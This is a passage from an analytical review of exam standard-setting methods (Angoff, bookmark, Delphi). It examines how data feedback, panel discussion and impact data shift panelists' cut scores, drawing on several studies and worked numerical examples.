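The individual results don't support this conclusion. The correlation rose by at least 0.1 for 36 of the 46 physicians and fell for only three. The six highest final correlations were 0.94, 0.85, 0.85, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.65. For all 46 to average 0.21, the other 40 must have averaged about 0.12. If those 40 started near the panel's average of −0.10, their correlation with the false figures also rose by about 0.2. The unchanged average is weak evidence too, because inverted figures lower estimates on easy questions and raise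 them on hard ones, and these changes can cancel out.

Peabody's other two exercises used accurate figures and provide a rough comparison. One split physicians between an easier and a harder set of questions. The other included high scorers and physicians who had only just passed. Revisions are in percentage points.

| Panelists and figures | Number | Correlation with the figures shown, before and after | Average revision after a right answer | Average revision after a wrong answer |
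|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions, accurate figures | 85 | 0.59 to 0.65 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Harder questions, accurate figures | 83 | 0.62 to 0.70 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| High scorers, accurate figures | 66 | 0.38 to 0.54 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Just passed, accurate figures | 15 | 0.33 to 0.54 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Inverted figures | 46 | −0.10 to 0.21 | 5.5 | 6.7 |

The physicians who saw inverted figures made the largest revisions, even on questions they had answered correctly. This is to be expected, because the inverted figures were usually further from their estimates, but it is evidence against the idea that the physicians ignored the figures.

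Peabody is right that most of the physicians gave the figures limited weight. A physician who had estimated 70 percent, saw a figure of 20 percent and lowered the estimate by six points would have moved 12 percent of the way to the figure. Shifts of that size can raise the correlation between estimates and false figures by as much as it rose for the 40. Suppose a physician's estimates have a standard deviation of 12 points, the false figures have one of 20, and the correlation starts at −0.10. If every estimate moves 12 percent of the way to its figure, the correlation rises to 0.13. So a typical physician may have adjusted each estimate slightly toward the false figure, while a few copied nearly all the figures.

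The true influence may have been larger. An inverted figure is 100 minus the true one, so its correlation with any set of estimates is the same size as the true figure's but has the opposite sign. The physicians' first estimates must therefore have correlated only about 0.10 with the questions' real difficulty, compared with 0.60 and 0.37 in the two exercises with accurate figures. (Peabody gives −0.08, probably with the wrong sign.) The reason may be that physicians saw a figure after every question. By the time they made a "first" estimate for question 50, they had seen 49 false figures, which may already have distorted their sense of what borderline candidates can do. A comparison of estimates before and after each figure would miss that effect. This explanation is only a possibility, because the three exercises used different physicians and questions, and the mistake left no comparison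 group that saw accurate figures for the same questions.

Peabody thinks the more important influence was whether physicians could answer the question themselves. When the figures were accurate, physicians revised their estimates two to five times as much after a wrong answer as after a right one. A physician who gets a question wrong has good reason to think it is harder than it looked. But the software showed the correct answer and the conditional p-value together, so we can't tell which prompted the revision. Physicians also probably made more mistakes on hard questions, where their first estimates may have been further from the figures.

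Separate evidence suggests that panelists' own answers affect their estimates. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) asked panelists to answer 45 questions before rating them, and found that they gave significantly lower estimates for the questions they had answered incorrectly. Peabody recommends choosing panelists who can answer the questions, and argues that members of the public would rely so heavily on the data that inviting them to set a medical standard would make little sense. The inverted figures weaken the case for the first recommendation, because most of the panelists who saw them still moved towards the false figures, even though they were certified physicians who had scored well on a recent examination.

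### How a panel can reproduce the old pass mark

Accurate conditional p-values have a different problem, because staff must calculate them from the existing pass mark, B. The values for all the questions add up to the score that an examinee exactly at B should earn, so a panel that copies them will recommend the existing standard. Peabody calls this a "self-fulfilling prophecy" when discussing a panelist from the general public, but the same is true of any panelist who copies the values.

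In an invented example, a five-question test has an existing standard of B = 1. A new panel believes the standard should be B = 2, and it perfectly estimates how an examinee at that level would perform.

| Question difficulty (D) | Conditional p-value shown (B = 1) | Panel's own estimate (B = 2) | Estimate halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
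| 2 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Cut score | 2.50 | 3.33 | 2.92 |

The panel has made no mistake about any of the five questions and simply wants a stricter standard, but the feedback makes it look wrong on all of them, always in the same direction. If the panel copies the figures, its cut score falls from 3.33 to 2.50, the old pass mark. Moving halfway towards the figures on each question would still lose half of the increase it wanted.

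Researchers who measure only correlations would miss this effect of copying. The panel's own estimates already correlate at 0.98 with the conditional p-values, because correlation depends on how the questions compare with one another and ignores the overall level. Copying the p-values would raise the correlation to 1.00, which looks like a tiny improvement in accuracy, but would lower the cut score by a quarter. To find out whether panelists have kept their own standard, researchers should also check whether the panelists' cut scores moved towards the old one.

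Using real examinees instead of a formula doesn't avoid the problem. The UK examiners saw how "just-passing" candidates had done, but identifying those candidates requires a pass mark. The Council of Europe's manual suggests using people near the panel's own provisional cut score, which at least avoids relying on the old standard. But panelists who copied those results would all arrive at roughly the provisional cut score, so their agreement would add nothing to the panel's Round 1 decision.

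Keeping an old standard can be sensible, since candidates who sit an examination in different years should face the same requirement. An agency can do this openly through statistical equating, which MRCP(UK) adopted for the first part of its examination in 2008 and for the second in 2010. Some questions appear in more than one sitting, and staff use them with the Rasch model to put every sitting on a common scale. For the first part, they calculated that the pass mark of one 2008 sitting was 521 on this scale and applied that mark to later sittings. A few statistical staff could now do work that had taken seven to ten examiners at least a day.

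McManus and colleagues also report that results on the first part became a better predictor of results on the second, with the correlation rising from 0.605 to 0.623. They treat this as strong evidence for equating, but the increase is small and the two figures come from different candidates in different years. Equating also can't show whether 521 was the right mark to begin with. The board still holds an Angoff exercise every couple of years to check the standard. If its examiners copied the results of just-passing candidates as their estimates, the check would tend to confirm 521 whatever they really thought.

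### Feedback that leaves the standard to the panelist

Withholding the data would protect panelists' independence but leave their poor estimates of difficulty uncorrected. Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016) concluded from a computer simulation that a second Angoff round is redundant unless panelists receive additional test data (*Insights into the Angoff method*). That conclusion is probably too strong, because real panelists can also use a second round to fix estimates they made after misunderstanding an instruction. But Peabody reviews several studies in which estimates moved closer to the questions' actual difficulty only after panelists saw data.

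One option is to show panelists separate results for each tenth of the score range, as Margolis and Clauser's licensing panels saw. A panelist might see that 40 percent of the weakest tenth answered an item correctly, 60 percent of the third tenth and 90 percent of the strongest. She must still decide where a borderline examinee belongs in that range, so in principle she sets the standard herself.

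Peabody describes a 2013 test of this kind of data by Clauser, Mee and Margolis, who randomly assigned panelists to two groups. Both groups saw what percentage of examinees had chosen each wrong answer, but only one also saw the results for each tenth of the score range. That group's final estimates correlated more highly with the conditional p-values and less highly with the panelists' own first estimates. So panelists make more use of data that bear more directly on the question they have to answer. Correlations can't show whether they also gave up part of their standard.

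The two groups' first estimates also correlated more strongly with each other than with the conditional p-values. Before seeing any data, panelists apparently shared some idea of difficulty that examinees' results didn't reflect. This could be a shared mistake, since physicians may think a topic is easy because they deal with it every day, while new graduates rarely see it. It could also be a shared expectation about what a competent doctor ought to know, which is the expertise a testing agency wants from a panel. Using the data improves the estimates if it removes the mistake, but not if it removes the expectation. An experiment that measures only estimates can't separate the two, though written reasons for each large revision would help.

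The bookmark method also divides the work, with staff ordering the questions by difficulty for the panel. A panelist with a firm standard should reach about the same cut score whether the booklet contains mostly easy or mostly hard questions. Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues varied the difficulty of the booklets in *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments* (2017) and found that the cut scores could differ substantially as a result. Panelists may be responding partly to a page's position in the booklet. If someone tends to stop about a third of the way through any booklet, a harder booklet will produce a higher cut score. So even when panelists don't have to estimate difficulty, the standard may not come from them.

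Another approach is to tell panelists where their own estimates conflict. Suppose the invented panel's estimate for the question of difficulty 1 had been 0.45 instead of 0.73. Its five estimates would then add up to 3.05, the expected score of an examinee at about B = 1.65. The Rasch model gives that examinee a 66 percent chance on this question, so 0.45 looks too low beside the panel's other estimates. Staff could tell the panel to review that question without mentioning the existing pass mark. The original estimates all fit B = 2, so staff would have no conflict to point out, but conditional p-values based on the old pass mark would make all five look too high.

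Harrison (2013), in *The effects of intrajudge consistency feedback in an Angoff standard-setting procedure*, tested this kind of feedback in a randomized experiment. In three rounds, 36 people with teaching experience estimated how barely proficient examinees would do on 50 vocabulary questions. Between rounds, 18 received question-by-question feedback on how consistent their own estimates were with one another, and the other 18 did a different task. Consistency improved significantly more in the feedback group. The feedback contained no numbers (Harrison, 2015, *Non-numeric Intrajudge Consistency Feedback in an Angoff Procedure*), so panelists had no figure to copy. Its effect was stronger after the first round than after the second.

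The feedback also seems to have helped panelists agree, although it concerned only their own judgments. Harrison found that the unexplained share of variation in estimates fell from 36 to 23 percent between the first and third rounds, and the standard error of the cut score fell from 1.49 to 1.38. Harrison estimates that the benefit was about the same as that of adding two panelists. Cut scores became more spread out among panelists who did not receive the feedback.

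This is the best evidence that information based on examinees' results can improve judgments without handing panelists a cut score. But it comes from one small experiment on a vocabulary test, conducted outside a live panel. The feedback also can't detect a standard that is too high or too low throughout, because estimates that are all equally demanding are consistent with each other. A consistency check may also flag an estimate that a panelist has good reason to keep, such as when schools have only just begun to teach the topic.

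## What does discussion change, and does closer agreement mean a better cut?

Discussion usually brings panelists' cut scores closer together, but it does little by itself to help them predict how examinees will do. Researchers often take closer agreement as a good sign. In the dissertation on 18 licensing panels, for instance, Margolis counted the narrower spread of final cut scores as evidence that the procedure was valid. But panelists may agree because they have corrected one another's mistakes or because nobody wanted to disagree with the group, and the final spread can be the same in both cases.

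Researchers can check an Angoff estimate against the results of real borderline examinees, once they have decided which examinees are borderline. A cut score also depends on how much the panel wants to demand, so researchers can't check it the same way. The experiments on discussion therefore mostly measure how well panelists predict examinees' results.

### One panel and two tests

Novaković's study of a British fitness-teaching certificate tried to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of data. Seven panelists, five of whom had used the Angoff method before, first estimated at home how borderline students would do on two multiple-choice tests. They then met to discuss each question on Test 1 and could revise their estimates. An hour later, they did the same for Test 2, but also saw what percentage of all students had answered each question correctly.

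The chairperson told the panelists to predict what borderline students would do, regardless of what they thought such students should know. During the discussion, panelists could say whether an estimate was high or low, but the chairperson asked them not to mention the number, to reduce the influence of the more vocal members.

Novaković checked the estimates against real borderline students. Earlier results on the same questions implied a pass mark of 18 for both tests, so Novaković counted students as borderline if they scored within one standard error of measurement of 18. This group included 38 of the 105 students who took Test 1 and 46 of the 117 who took Test 2.

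| | Test 1: discussion only | Test 2: discussion and item performance data |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 27 | 28 |
| Estimates changed per panelist, on average | 5.14 | 11.29 |
| Fewest and most changes by one panelist | 0 and 10 | 1 and 22 |
| Correlation with borderline students' results, before and after | 0.23 to 0.19 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| Panel's pass mark, before and after | 21 to 21 | 20 to 19 |

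After discussion alone, the panelists' estimates were about as far from the borderline students' results as before. The correlation between estimates and results fell slightly, but with 27 questions its standard error is about 0.2, so the fall is too small to show that discussion made the estimates worse. On Test 2, where the panelists also had data, their average error per question fell by 2.6 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance (P = 0.005).

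The pass mark on Test 2 fell by a full mark only because of rounding. Estimates dropped by an average of 1.5 percentage points per question, or about 0.4 of a mark over the whole test, and even that drop could easily be due to chance (P = 0.13).

The rise in the correlation from 0.60 to 0.79 also overstates the improvement. The 46 borderline students were among the 117 whose results the panelists saw, so the figures already included part of what the panelists were trying to estimate. Still, they didn't simply copy the figures. That would have given a pass mark of 16, the average score of all the students, but the panel stayed at 19.

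Novaković acknowledges that the order of the meetings is a problem, because the panelists had already practised on Test 1 and heard one another's views before they saw any data. Novaković wanted a second panel to judge the tests in the opposite order but could not recruit enough people. Some of the difference between the two meetings may also come from the tests themselves. Before anyone had met, the panelists' estimates correlated at 0.23 with the results on Test 1 and 0.60 with those on Test 2, so they understood the second test much better from the start. And since the chairperson kept exact numbers out of the conversation, discussion may have had less effect than it would in a panel that shares them.

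The members of this panel still differed from one another after both meetings. Novaković takes this as a sign that they kept their own views. That is plausible, but a moderate narrowing of their differences would be hard to detect with only seven people.

### Agreement without better predictions

Three American studies that Peabody summarises support Novaković's main finding. Busch and Jaeger (1990), who worked with the National Teacher Examinations, found that panelists' ratings moved closer to the questions' real difficulty only after they had seen item performance data. In Clauser, Swanson and Harik (2002), which followed three groups of panelists, discussion pulled each group's ratings towards the group's average, but the ratings' correlation with conditional p-values stayed at its pre-training level until the panelists received data.

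In the third study, Clauser, Harik and colleagues (2009) examined the effect of group discussion, then of examinee data. After discussion, panelists' ratings correlated more strongly with one another but no more strongly with the questions' actual difficulty. The panelists then saw how often examinees in several score groups, including those near the cut score, had answered each question correctly. After they saw these data, the correlation with difficulty rose substantially. Peabody takes this to mean that discussion without data is of little use in standard setting.

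That conclusion may be too harsh, because correlations ignore the overall level of the estimates, and discussion may help most by correcting that level. If a panelist lowers every estimate by 10 points after a colleague notices that she has pictured an average student, her cut score is much better, but the correlation between her estimates and difficulty doesn't change.

Two results suggest that such corrections are too rare to make much difference. Novaković measured both the size of the errors and the correlation, and neither improved after discussion alone. *Insights into the Angoff method* cites an experiment by Clauser and colleagues in which discussion without test results reduced the variation among panelists' estimates but did not bring those estimates closer to the percentages of examinees who answered correctly. Discussion could still greatly help the occasional panelist who has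 misread the instructions.

Discussion probably fails to improve predictions because panelists tend to be wrong about the same questions, so nobody in the room can correct the others. The first estimates in the 2013 experiment by Clauser, Mee and Margolis suggested such shared errors. Item performance data come from outside the panel, so they can reveal a mistake that the whole panel shares.

It also isn't clear that panels converge because of good arguments. In two Dutch projects that used the bookmark method, researchers analysed recordings of 15 small-group discussions about reading and mathematics standards. Members' cut scores moved closer together within the groups, though some groups raised their cut scores and others lowered them. Groups that talked longer did not gain more agreement, and neither did groups that argued more about what pupils learn. A panel may therefore converge even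 if it has barely discussed the questions.

Panelists sometimes disagree about what the cut score is for, and more information about the questions won't settle that. Katz (2019), in *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition*, describes focus groups that Ferdous and Plake held during a standard-setting study. All the panelists said they considered the descriptions of the performance levels. But those with the lowest cut scores said they had also considered the testing requirements of the No Child Left Behind Act, a US law that held schools responsible for their results, while those with higher cut scores had not. If the two groups had compromised on a score between theirs, it would have mixed a judgment about pupils with a judgment about the law, and the smaller spread would have hidden the disagreement from the board that had to adopt the standard.

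Katz also describes McGinty's notes on panel discussions. McGinty found that panelists were particularly confused about which decisions were matters of policy, and that they mixed up what successful examinees *should* be able to do with what a borderline examinee *would* do. Discussion is a good time for staff to notice this confusion and clear it up, which would be useful even if the panelists came no closer to agreement.

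### What convergence does to the numbers

When 260 experts gave ratings for 38 licensing examinations, they generally moved towards their group's average after discussion. The invented panel of five shows how this affects the cut score. Its members began at 22, 24, 26, 28 and 35, with a mean of 27. Suppose each learns the mean and moves halfway towards it. The last column of the table shows the result if the panelist at 35 refuses to move and the other four still go halfway.

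| | Round 1 | All five move halfway | The panelist at 35 refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual cut scores | 22, 24, 26, 28, 35 | 24.5, 25.5, 26.5, 27.5, 31 | 24.5, 25.5, 26.5, 27.5, 35 |
| Mean | 27 | 27 | 27.8 |
| Median | 26 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Standard deviation | 5.0 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

When all five move halfway to the mean, the standard deviation halves and the mean doesn't change, but nobody has learned anything about the test or the examinees. If they did the same again, the standard deviation would fall to 1.25 and the mean would still be 27.

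Any error that the panelists share also remains. Suppose all five overlooked the fact that borderline students had never been taught one of the topics, and this made each cut score three points too high. The mean would have been 24 without the mistake, but it is still 27 after the panelists converge, and the panel now looks more certain of it. The standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of panelists, falls from 2.24 to 1.12. A cut score of 24 was 1.3 standard errors from the panel's mean in Round 1, well within the range of chance, and is now 2.7 standard errors away.

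The distinction can be written as a formula. If panelists share an error of *b* points, and their individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of *s*, the expected squared error of the mean of *n* panelists is

b² + s²/n.

With *b* = 3, *s* = 5 and *n* = 5, this is 9 + 5 = 14. If the panel had 20 independent members, the second term would fall to 1.25 and the first would still be 9. After everyone moves halfway, an analyst who calculates the second term from the new standard deviation of 2.5 will also get 1.25. The panel of five then looks as precise as an independent panel of 20, although its cut score has not changed and is just as likely to be wrong.

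Researchers sometimes count the narrower spread as a gain in precision. Fowell, Fewtrell and McLaughlin (2008), in *Estimating the Minimum Number of Judges Required for Test-centred Standard Setting*, analysed panels for written papers at Liverpool's medical school. They calculated that keeping the typical error in the pass mark below 2 percent required at least ten judges before discussion but only six after it. They concluded that discussion makes the standard more reliable.

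The calculation is sound if discussion helps judges correct their individual mistakes, but not if they have only moved towards one another, because their agreement is then not independent confirmation. If a panel talked until everyone gave the same number, its standard error would be zero, and the school could conclude that one judge is enough. The Korean physicians' standard error fell from 4.45 to 0.91 points over five rounds, but a second panel of 14, with its own discussions, might not have finished within a point or two of their 198.

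When the panelist at 35 refuses to move, the mean rises from 27 to 27.8. The others have made a concession and she has not. If the panel rounds up to 28, another 14 of the 200 examinees fail. In each further round where the other four move halfway to the latest mean, the distance between that mean and 35 shrinks by a tenth:

mean after *k* rounds = 35 − 8 × 0.9ᵏ.

When the panelist at 35 holds out, the mean is 29.2 after three rounds. If the panelist at 22 had held out instead, the mean would have dropped to 26.5 after the first round. With the panelist at 35 holding out, the standard deviation still falls from 5 to 4.2, so anyone looking only at the spread would think the panel was coming to an agreement.

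Using the median limits the direct effect of an extreme first vote, but that vote can still shift the median by influencing other panelists during discussion. In the table, the median rises from 26 to 26.5 whether or not the panelist at 35 moves, because the middle panelist moves towards a mean that the high score had raised. The 12 examinees in the example with 26 marks would pass under the first median and fail under the second.

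A panelist who refuses to change her rating may still be right. She may be the only person who has noticed that a question contains a clue to its own answer. Her rating affects the mean in the same way whether she is well informed or just stubborn, so staff need to know her reasons before they can tell whether the change in the mean is an improvement.

### A simulation with a known right answer

Real panels have no correct cut score to compare with the one they recommend, so Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues used simulation in *Insights into the Angoff method*. They simulated 4,900 panels of 5 to 80 judges, with tests of 5 to 80 questions, and set the correct value for every question at zero. A panel's error was the distance of its cut score from zero.

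Each simulated judge had an accuracy, which determined the size of the judge's random errors, and a stringency, which pushed the judge's scores up or down. In the second round, judges also differed in "leadership", meaning the weight of their scores in the panel's average. Leadership depended partly on expertise and partly on a social quality unrelated to expertise. The simulation did not give judges any test results.

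Panels' average error rose from 0.060 in the first round to 0.0613 in the second, a difference that was statistically significant only because there were so many panels. Panels whose judges agreed more closely tended to be nearer the right answer, but the spread within a panel explained only 5.1 percent of the variation in its error, so agreement was a poor guide to accuracy.

The first of these results follows largely from the simulation's design, because the second round changed only how much each judge counted. If five judges are equally good and independent, the most precise average gives each a weight of 0.2. If one forceful judge gets 0.4 and the others get 0.15 each, the standard error of the average rises by 12 percent. In the simulation, leadership was partly linked to expertise, so some of the extra weight went to better judges. This seems to have roughly made up for the weight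 that went to judges who were merely influential.

The simulated judges couldn't explain anything to each other, so the simulation can't show whether explanations help. A real panelist might point out that question 9 has two defensible answers, and several colleagues might lower their estimates for a good reason. The simulation does show that a panel gains nothing on average by deferring to whoever is most persuasive.

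The simulation was also more favourable than real life because it drew each judge's stringency from a distribution centred on zero, so strict and lenient judges tended to cancel out. If all the judges leaned the same way, as a panel of specialists might, the panel's error would be larger and averaging could not remove it. Agreement would probably then be an even worse guide to accuracy, because the judges could agree closely and all be too strict.

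### When people gain from seeing other estimates

Research on group estimates is more encouraging about exchanging judgments, provided it is done in certain ways. The Delphi method was designed to let experts learn from each other without the pressures of a meeting. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) describes the usual procedure, in which members first make independent judgments and a moderator then shares everyone's judgments and reasons anonymously. Members can then revise their judgments, and the process repeats until they reach a consensus. In a 1999 review cited in the same paper, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups did better than sets of people working independently in most studies that compared them, and usually better than ordinary discussion groups too.

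In *The Effects of a Delphi Modification of the Angoff-Jaeger Standard-Setting Procedure*, Jaeger and Busch (1984) worked with school teachers and university staff who were recommending standards for teacher-education applicants in North Carolina. All the participants saw feedback about the ratings and then reconsidered their own. One group did this without discussion, while the researchers encouraged members of the other to explain their recommendations. The spread of recommendations fell substantially more in the group that talked. Discussion therefore had an effect beyond that of seeing other people's ratings, but the larger fall in spread doesn't show which group ended with the better standard.

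Estimation experiments with known answers can show whether a group has improved, but their results appear to conflict. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 people answer each factual question five times in a row. Some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw all the answers, and a comparison group saw neither. Among people who saw others' answers, estimates converged and confidence rose, but the group's collective error did not improve.

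Lorenz and colleagues also point out that the right answer can end up at the edge of a group's range. If the members of the invented panel would have averaged 24 without their shared mistake, that number was inside their Round 1 range of 22 to 35. After everyone moved halfway to the mean, the range was 24.5 to 31, which excludes 24. A board member who looked only at the final round would assume that no panelist had thought 24 was reasonable.

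In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) arranged people in networks and let them revise their estimates after seeing those of their neighbours. When everyone had about the same influence, the group's estimate became more accurate even as individual estimates grew more alike. This can happen because people with better first estimates tend to revise them less, so the average moves towards their estimates. When one central person had much more influence than the others, the group's estimate was more likely to get worse.

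The drift in the five-person panel is the same process. Whether exchange helps depends on whether the people who hold firm know more than the others. Suppose the right answer is 25, and the panelists at 24 and 26 are confident for good reasons and stay put. If the other three move halfway to 27, the cuts become 24, 24.5, 26, 27.5 and 31, and the mean falls from 27 to 26.6, which is closer to the right answer even though nobody knew it. But if the panelist at 35 is the confident one and stays put, the mean moves away from 25.

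*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of face-to-face discussion with a live crowd of 5,180 people. People first answered general-knowledge questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The groups' average answer was much more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers, and so was the average of just four groups.

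These experiments suggest that discussion is most useful in small groups that don't influence one another. People in each group can compare reasons and discard bad answers, while mistakes can still cancel out across groups. A large panel that talks as one group loses that cancellation, especially if it starts talking before anyone has written down a judgment.

A standard formula shows how much it could lose. If *n* people's errors correlate with one another at *r*, their average is only as precise as that of

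n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. Fifteen panelists whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth about three independent ones. They may have such a correlation from the start because of their similar training. A conversation before the first vote can add to it, by giving everyone the same early remark or example to start from. If they vote first, the agency at least has a record of what each person thought beforehand.

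The lessons of these experiments may apply only partly to pass marks. A question like the height of the Eiffel Tower has a correct answer. Panelists' estimates of difficulty are similar, so the lessons probably carry over fairly well to them. But there is no correct answer to look up for how much to require of a new doctor or teacher. Better discussion of that question might produce clearer reasons, and the panelists could reasonably still disagree at the end.

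### Pressure to conform and ways to reduce it

Panelists may also change a judgment because disagreeing is uncomfortable. Fitzpatrick raised this concern about standard-setting panels in 1984. It might arise, for example, when a junior teacher has to defend an unusual estimate in front of a head of department. Zahra and Belfield used ten years of Angoff judgments from medical and dental schools to examine whether changes after discussion were related to a judge's expertise and seniority. They argue that social factors matter as much as educational ones, and that staff should train panelists to recognise them.

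The simplest protection against group pressure is to have panelists vote privately after the discussion as well as before it. A panelist can then keep her own estimate without having to argue for it. Staff can also leave names off the panel feedback. The chairperson in Novaković's study went further and kept exact estimates out of the conversation. That makes it harder for panelists to settle on the most confident speaker's number, but it also prevents them from asking why one of them estimates 40 percent and another 80.

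Private votes don't make the final judgments independent. *Effect of Group Performance on Subsequent Individual Performance* describes an experiment in which people discussed one set of judgments and reached a consensus, then worked alone on a related but different set. Their individual judgments were more similar than before the discussion. They were under no immediate pressure to agree, so the group had apparently changed how they approached the task. In a standard-setting panel, this could be an improvement if the members have adopted a better picture of the borderline examinee, but if the picture is wrong, they will take it into every later round, even if they vote privately.

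An agency can also choose not to require consensus. Katz notes that some panels settle the final cut score by consensus while others average the members' judgments. A consensus rule gives extra influence to anyone willing to hold out, as the panelist at 35 did, and puts pressure on the members who most want to go home to give in. With an average, the panel can finish without agreeing, and the board can see how far apart the panelists remain.

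Parallel panels are a stronger remedy because they test whether another group would arrive at a similar cut score. The agency randomly divides its panelists into two groups that train, discuss and vote separately. If their cut scores are 26 and 28, the average is 27 and its standard error is half the difference, or one point. Two panels give only a rough estimate of this error, but the estimate includes the effects of each group's training and discussion, which the spread within a single panel leaves out.

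The difference between panels can be large. By this rule, the two groups of dental specialists, with median pass marks of 49.75 and 66.12 percent, would have an average of about 58 percent and a standard error of about eight percentage points. *Exploring differences in individual and group judgements* reports that UK medical schools also set different standards for questions they share. To find out why, the researchers chose schools with low, medium and high standards and observed their meetings. Members of one school's panel could agree closely with each other and still differ from panel members at other schools who had read the same question.

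Using separate tables in one room is a cheaper but weaker way to check whether a standard is repeatable. South Carolina's five tables discussed their bookmarks separately through Round 2, so the differences between them at that point would be a useful measure of repeatability. Each table then presented its reasoning to the room, so any later agreement among the tables could not count as five separate results.

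Parallel panels need not add much expense for an agency that already recruits many people. In Shulruf and colleagues' simulation, panels gained little precision beyond 15 to 20 judges unless the test was very short. An agency with 30 panelists would therefore lose little precision by splitting them into two panels of 15. An agency with only eight would have a harder choice, because two panels of four could differ a good deal by chance.

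Parallel panels also have to be trained separately. Peabody suggests that the differences among the three groups in the 2002 study may have begun when each group discussed what a minimally acceptable person was like, before rating anything. If one trainer prepares both panels together and gives them the same mistaken picture of the borderline examinee, their cut scores may match closely and both be wrong.

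## Does it matter when and how panels see the impact data?

Staff can also test the effect of feedback by giving it to some parallel panels earlier than to others. ACT, the testing company that ran NAEP's standard-setting panels in the 1990s, tried this with impact data in June 1998. NAEP reports results at three levels, Basic, Proficient and Advanced, so each panelist recommends three cut scores. ACT wanted to find out what would happen if panelists could change their cut scores after learning what share of students would reach each level, a chance that panelists at NAEP's official meetings had never had.

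*Developing Achievement Levels for the 1998 NAEP in Civics Interim Report* (Loomis, Hanick and colleagues, 2000) describes the two-day trial. ACT was preparing a new civics standard, but the civics results were not ready, so panelists worked with 69 questions from the 1994 geography test. ACT divided the 43 panelists, about three quarters of them teachers, into four groups and tried to give each a similar mix of members.

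In Rounds 1 and 2, all four groups used a version of the Angoff method. In Round 3, panelists stopped rating questions and picked their cut scores directly. Two groups used an item map, which places the questions along the score scale in order of difficulty. The other two used a chart devised by Mark Reckase, one of ACT's advisers, which lists the expected result on every question for students at each score. One item-map group and one chart group saw impact data after every round. The other two groups first saw the data after Round 3, when they could still revise their cut scores.

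Until that point, the trial was close to a controlled comparison, which before-and-after studies of live panels lack. All four groups had discussed their ratings and seen panel feedback and item performance data, but only two of them knew how many students would reach each level. The table tracks the Basic cut score, on a scale with a mean of 155 and a standard deviation of 14.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 3 | Final | Share reaching Basic at the final cut |
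|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item map, impact data after every round | 136.4 | 149.7 | 149.7 | 67.1% |
| Item map, impact data only after Round 3 | 146.5 | 153.2 | 153.1 | 58.6% |
| Chart, impact data after every round | 145.9 | 149.2 | 145.9 | 75.1% |
| Chart, impact data only after Round 3 | 138.6 | 146.5 | 147.6 | 71.8% |

Loomis and colleagues found that timing made no significant difference. In Round 3, the two groups that had seen impact data and the two that hadn't set average Basic cut scores within half a point of each other. Early data went with a lower cut score among the item-map groups and a higher one among the chart groups. The groups with early data averaged 1.4 points lower at Proficient and 2.1 points lower at Advanced.

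These differences are small compared with those that arose by accident. In Round 1, before anyone had seen impact data, the four Basic cut scores differed by up to ten points. Three members of the item-map group with early data had misunderstood the instructions, which probably partly explains the group's low starting cut score.

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect of timing. Within each group, individual Basic cut scores in Round 3 had a typical standard deviation of 5.9 points. With about 20 people on each side of the comparison, the averages would have had to differ by 3.5 to 4 points to count as significant. A change of that size would move about 7 percent of students across the Basic cut score. The difference needed is actually larger, because this calculation treats panelists as independent even though they had talked to each other.

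The group sizes are also unclear. Loomis and colleagues give them as 10, 11, 11 and 11 when they describe the panelists, but as 7, 10, 9 and 9 when they report the results. Leaving out the panelists who misread the Round 1 instructions would explain the difference in the item-map groups but not in the chart groups.

After Round 3, all the groups discussed the impact data and could change their cut scores. The chart group that had already seen impact data twice made the largest revision, so surprise at the data can't explain the change. That group lowered its Basic cut score from 149.2 to 145.9, which raised the share of students reaching Basic from 68.2 to 75.1 percent. The two groups seeing the data for the first time changed their Basic cut scores by only 0.1 and 1.1 points.

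In their comments, twelve panelists said the impact data had little or no effect on their cut scores, and eleven described a positive effect, such as more confidence. Another eleven said the data had made them re-evaluate their cut scores. Only one panelist called the data highly influential.

ACT normally took five days for this process, and Loomis and colleagues acknowledge that two days probably gave panelists too little time to absorb everything. The final cut scores are also less informative than those from Round 3, because every group had seen impact data by the end. They can show whether early data had a different effect from late data, but not what a panel would have recommended without any.

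### A writing panel that changed its mind

ACT ran a parallel trial for the writing test, with 40 people in four groups of ten, and one group reacted much more strongly. Two groups used Reckase's chart, and two sorted students' test booklets into levels (Loomis, Hanick and colleagues, 2000, *Developing Achievement Levels for the 1998 NAEP in Writing Interim Report*). In each pair, one group saw impact data from the start and the other saw it only after its last regular round (Round 3 for the chart groups, Round 2 for the booklet groups). The table shows each group's Proficient cut scores.

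| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final | Share reaching Proficient, before and after the last revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, early impact data | 179.4 | 167.5 | 171.5 | 164.9 | 11.9% to 24.8% |
| Chart, late impact data | 164.6 | 166.3 | 165.7 | 154.4 | 22.3% to 53.4% |
| Booklets, early impact data | 157.1 | 156.8 | none | 157.6 | 44.8% to 42.8% |
| Booklets, late impact data | 160.6 | 154.3 | none | 156.3 | 52.3% to 47.0% |

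The chart group with late data had kept its Proficient cut score almost unchanged for three rounds. After it saw the impact data, it lowered the cut score by 11 points, and the share of students who would count as Proficient rose from 22 to 53 percent.

Loomis and colleagues summarise the writing trial, like the civics one, as showing "no compelling differences" due to timing. That is fair for the booklet groups, which ended within 1.3 points of each other, but not for the chart groups, where the group with early data ended 10.5 points higher. In the same summary, they acknowledge that this group's cut scores were higher.

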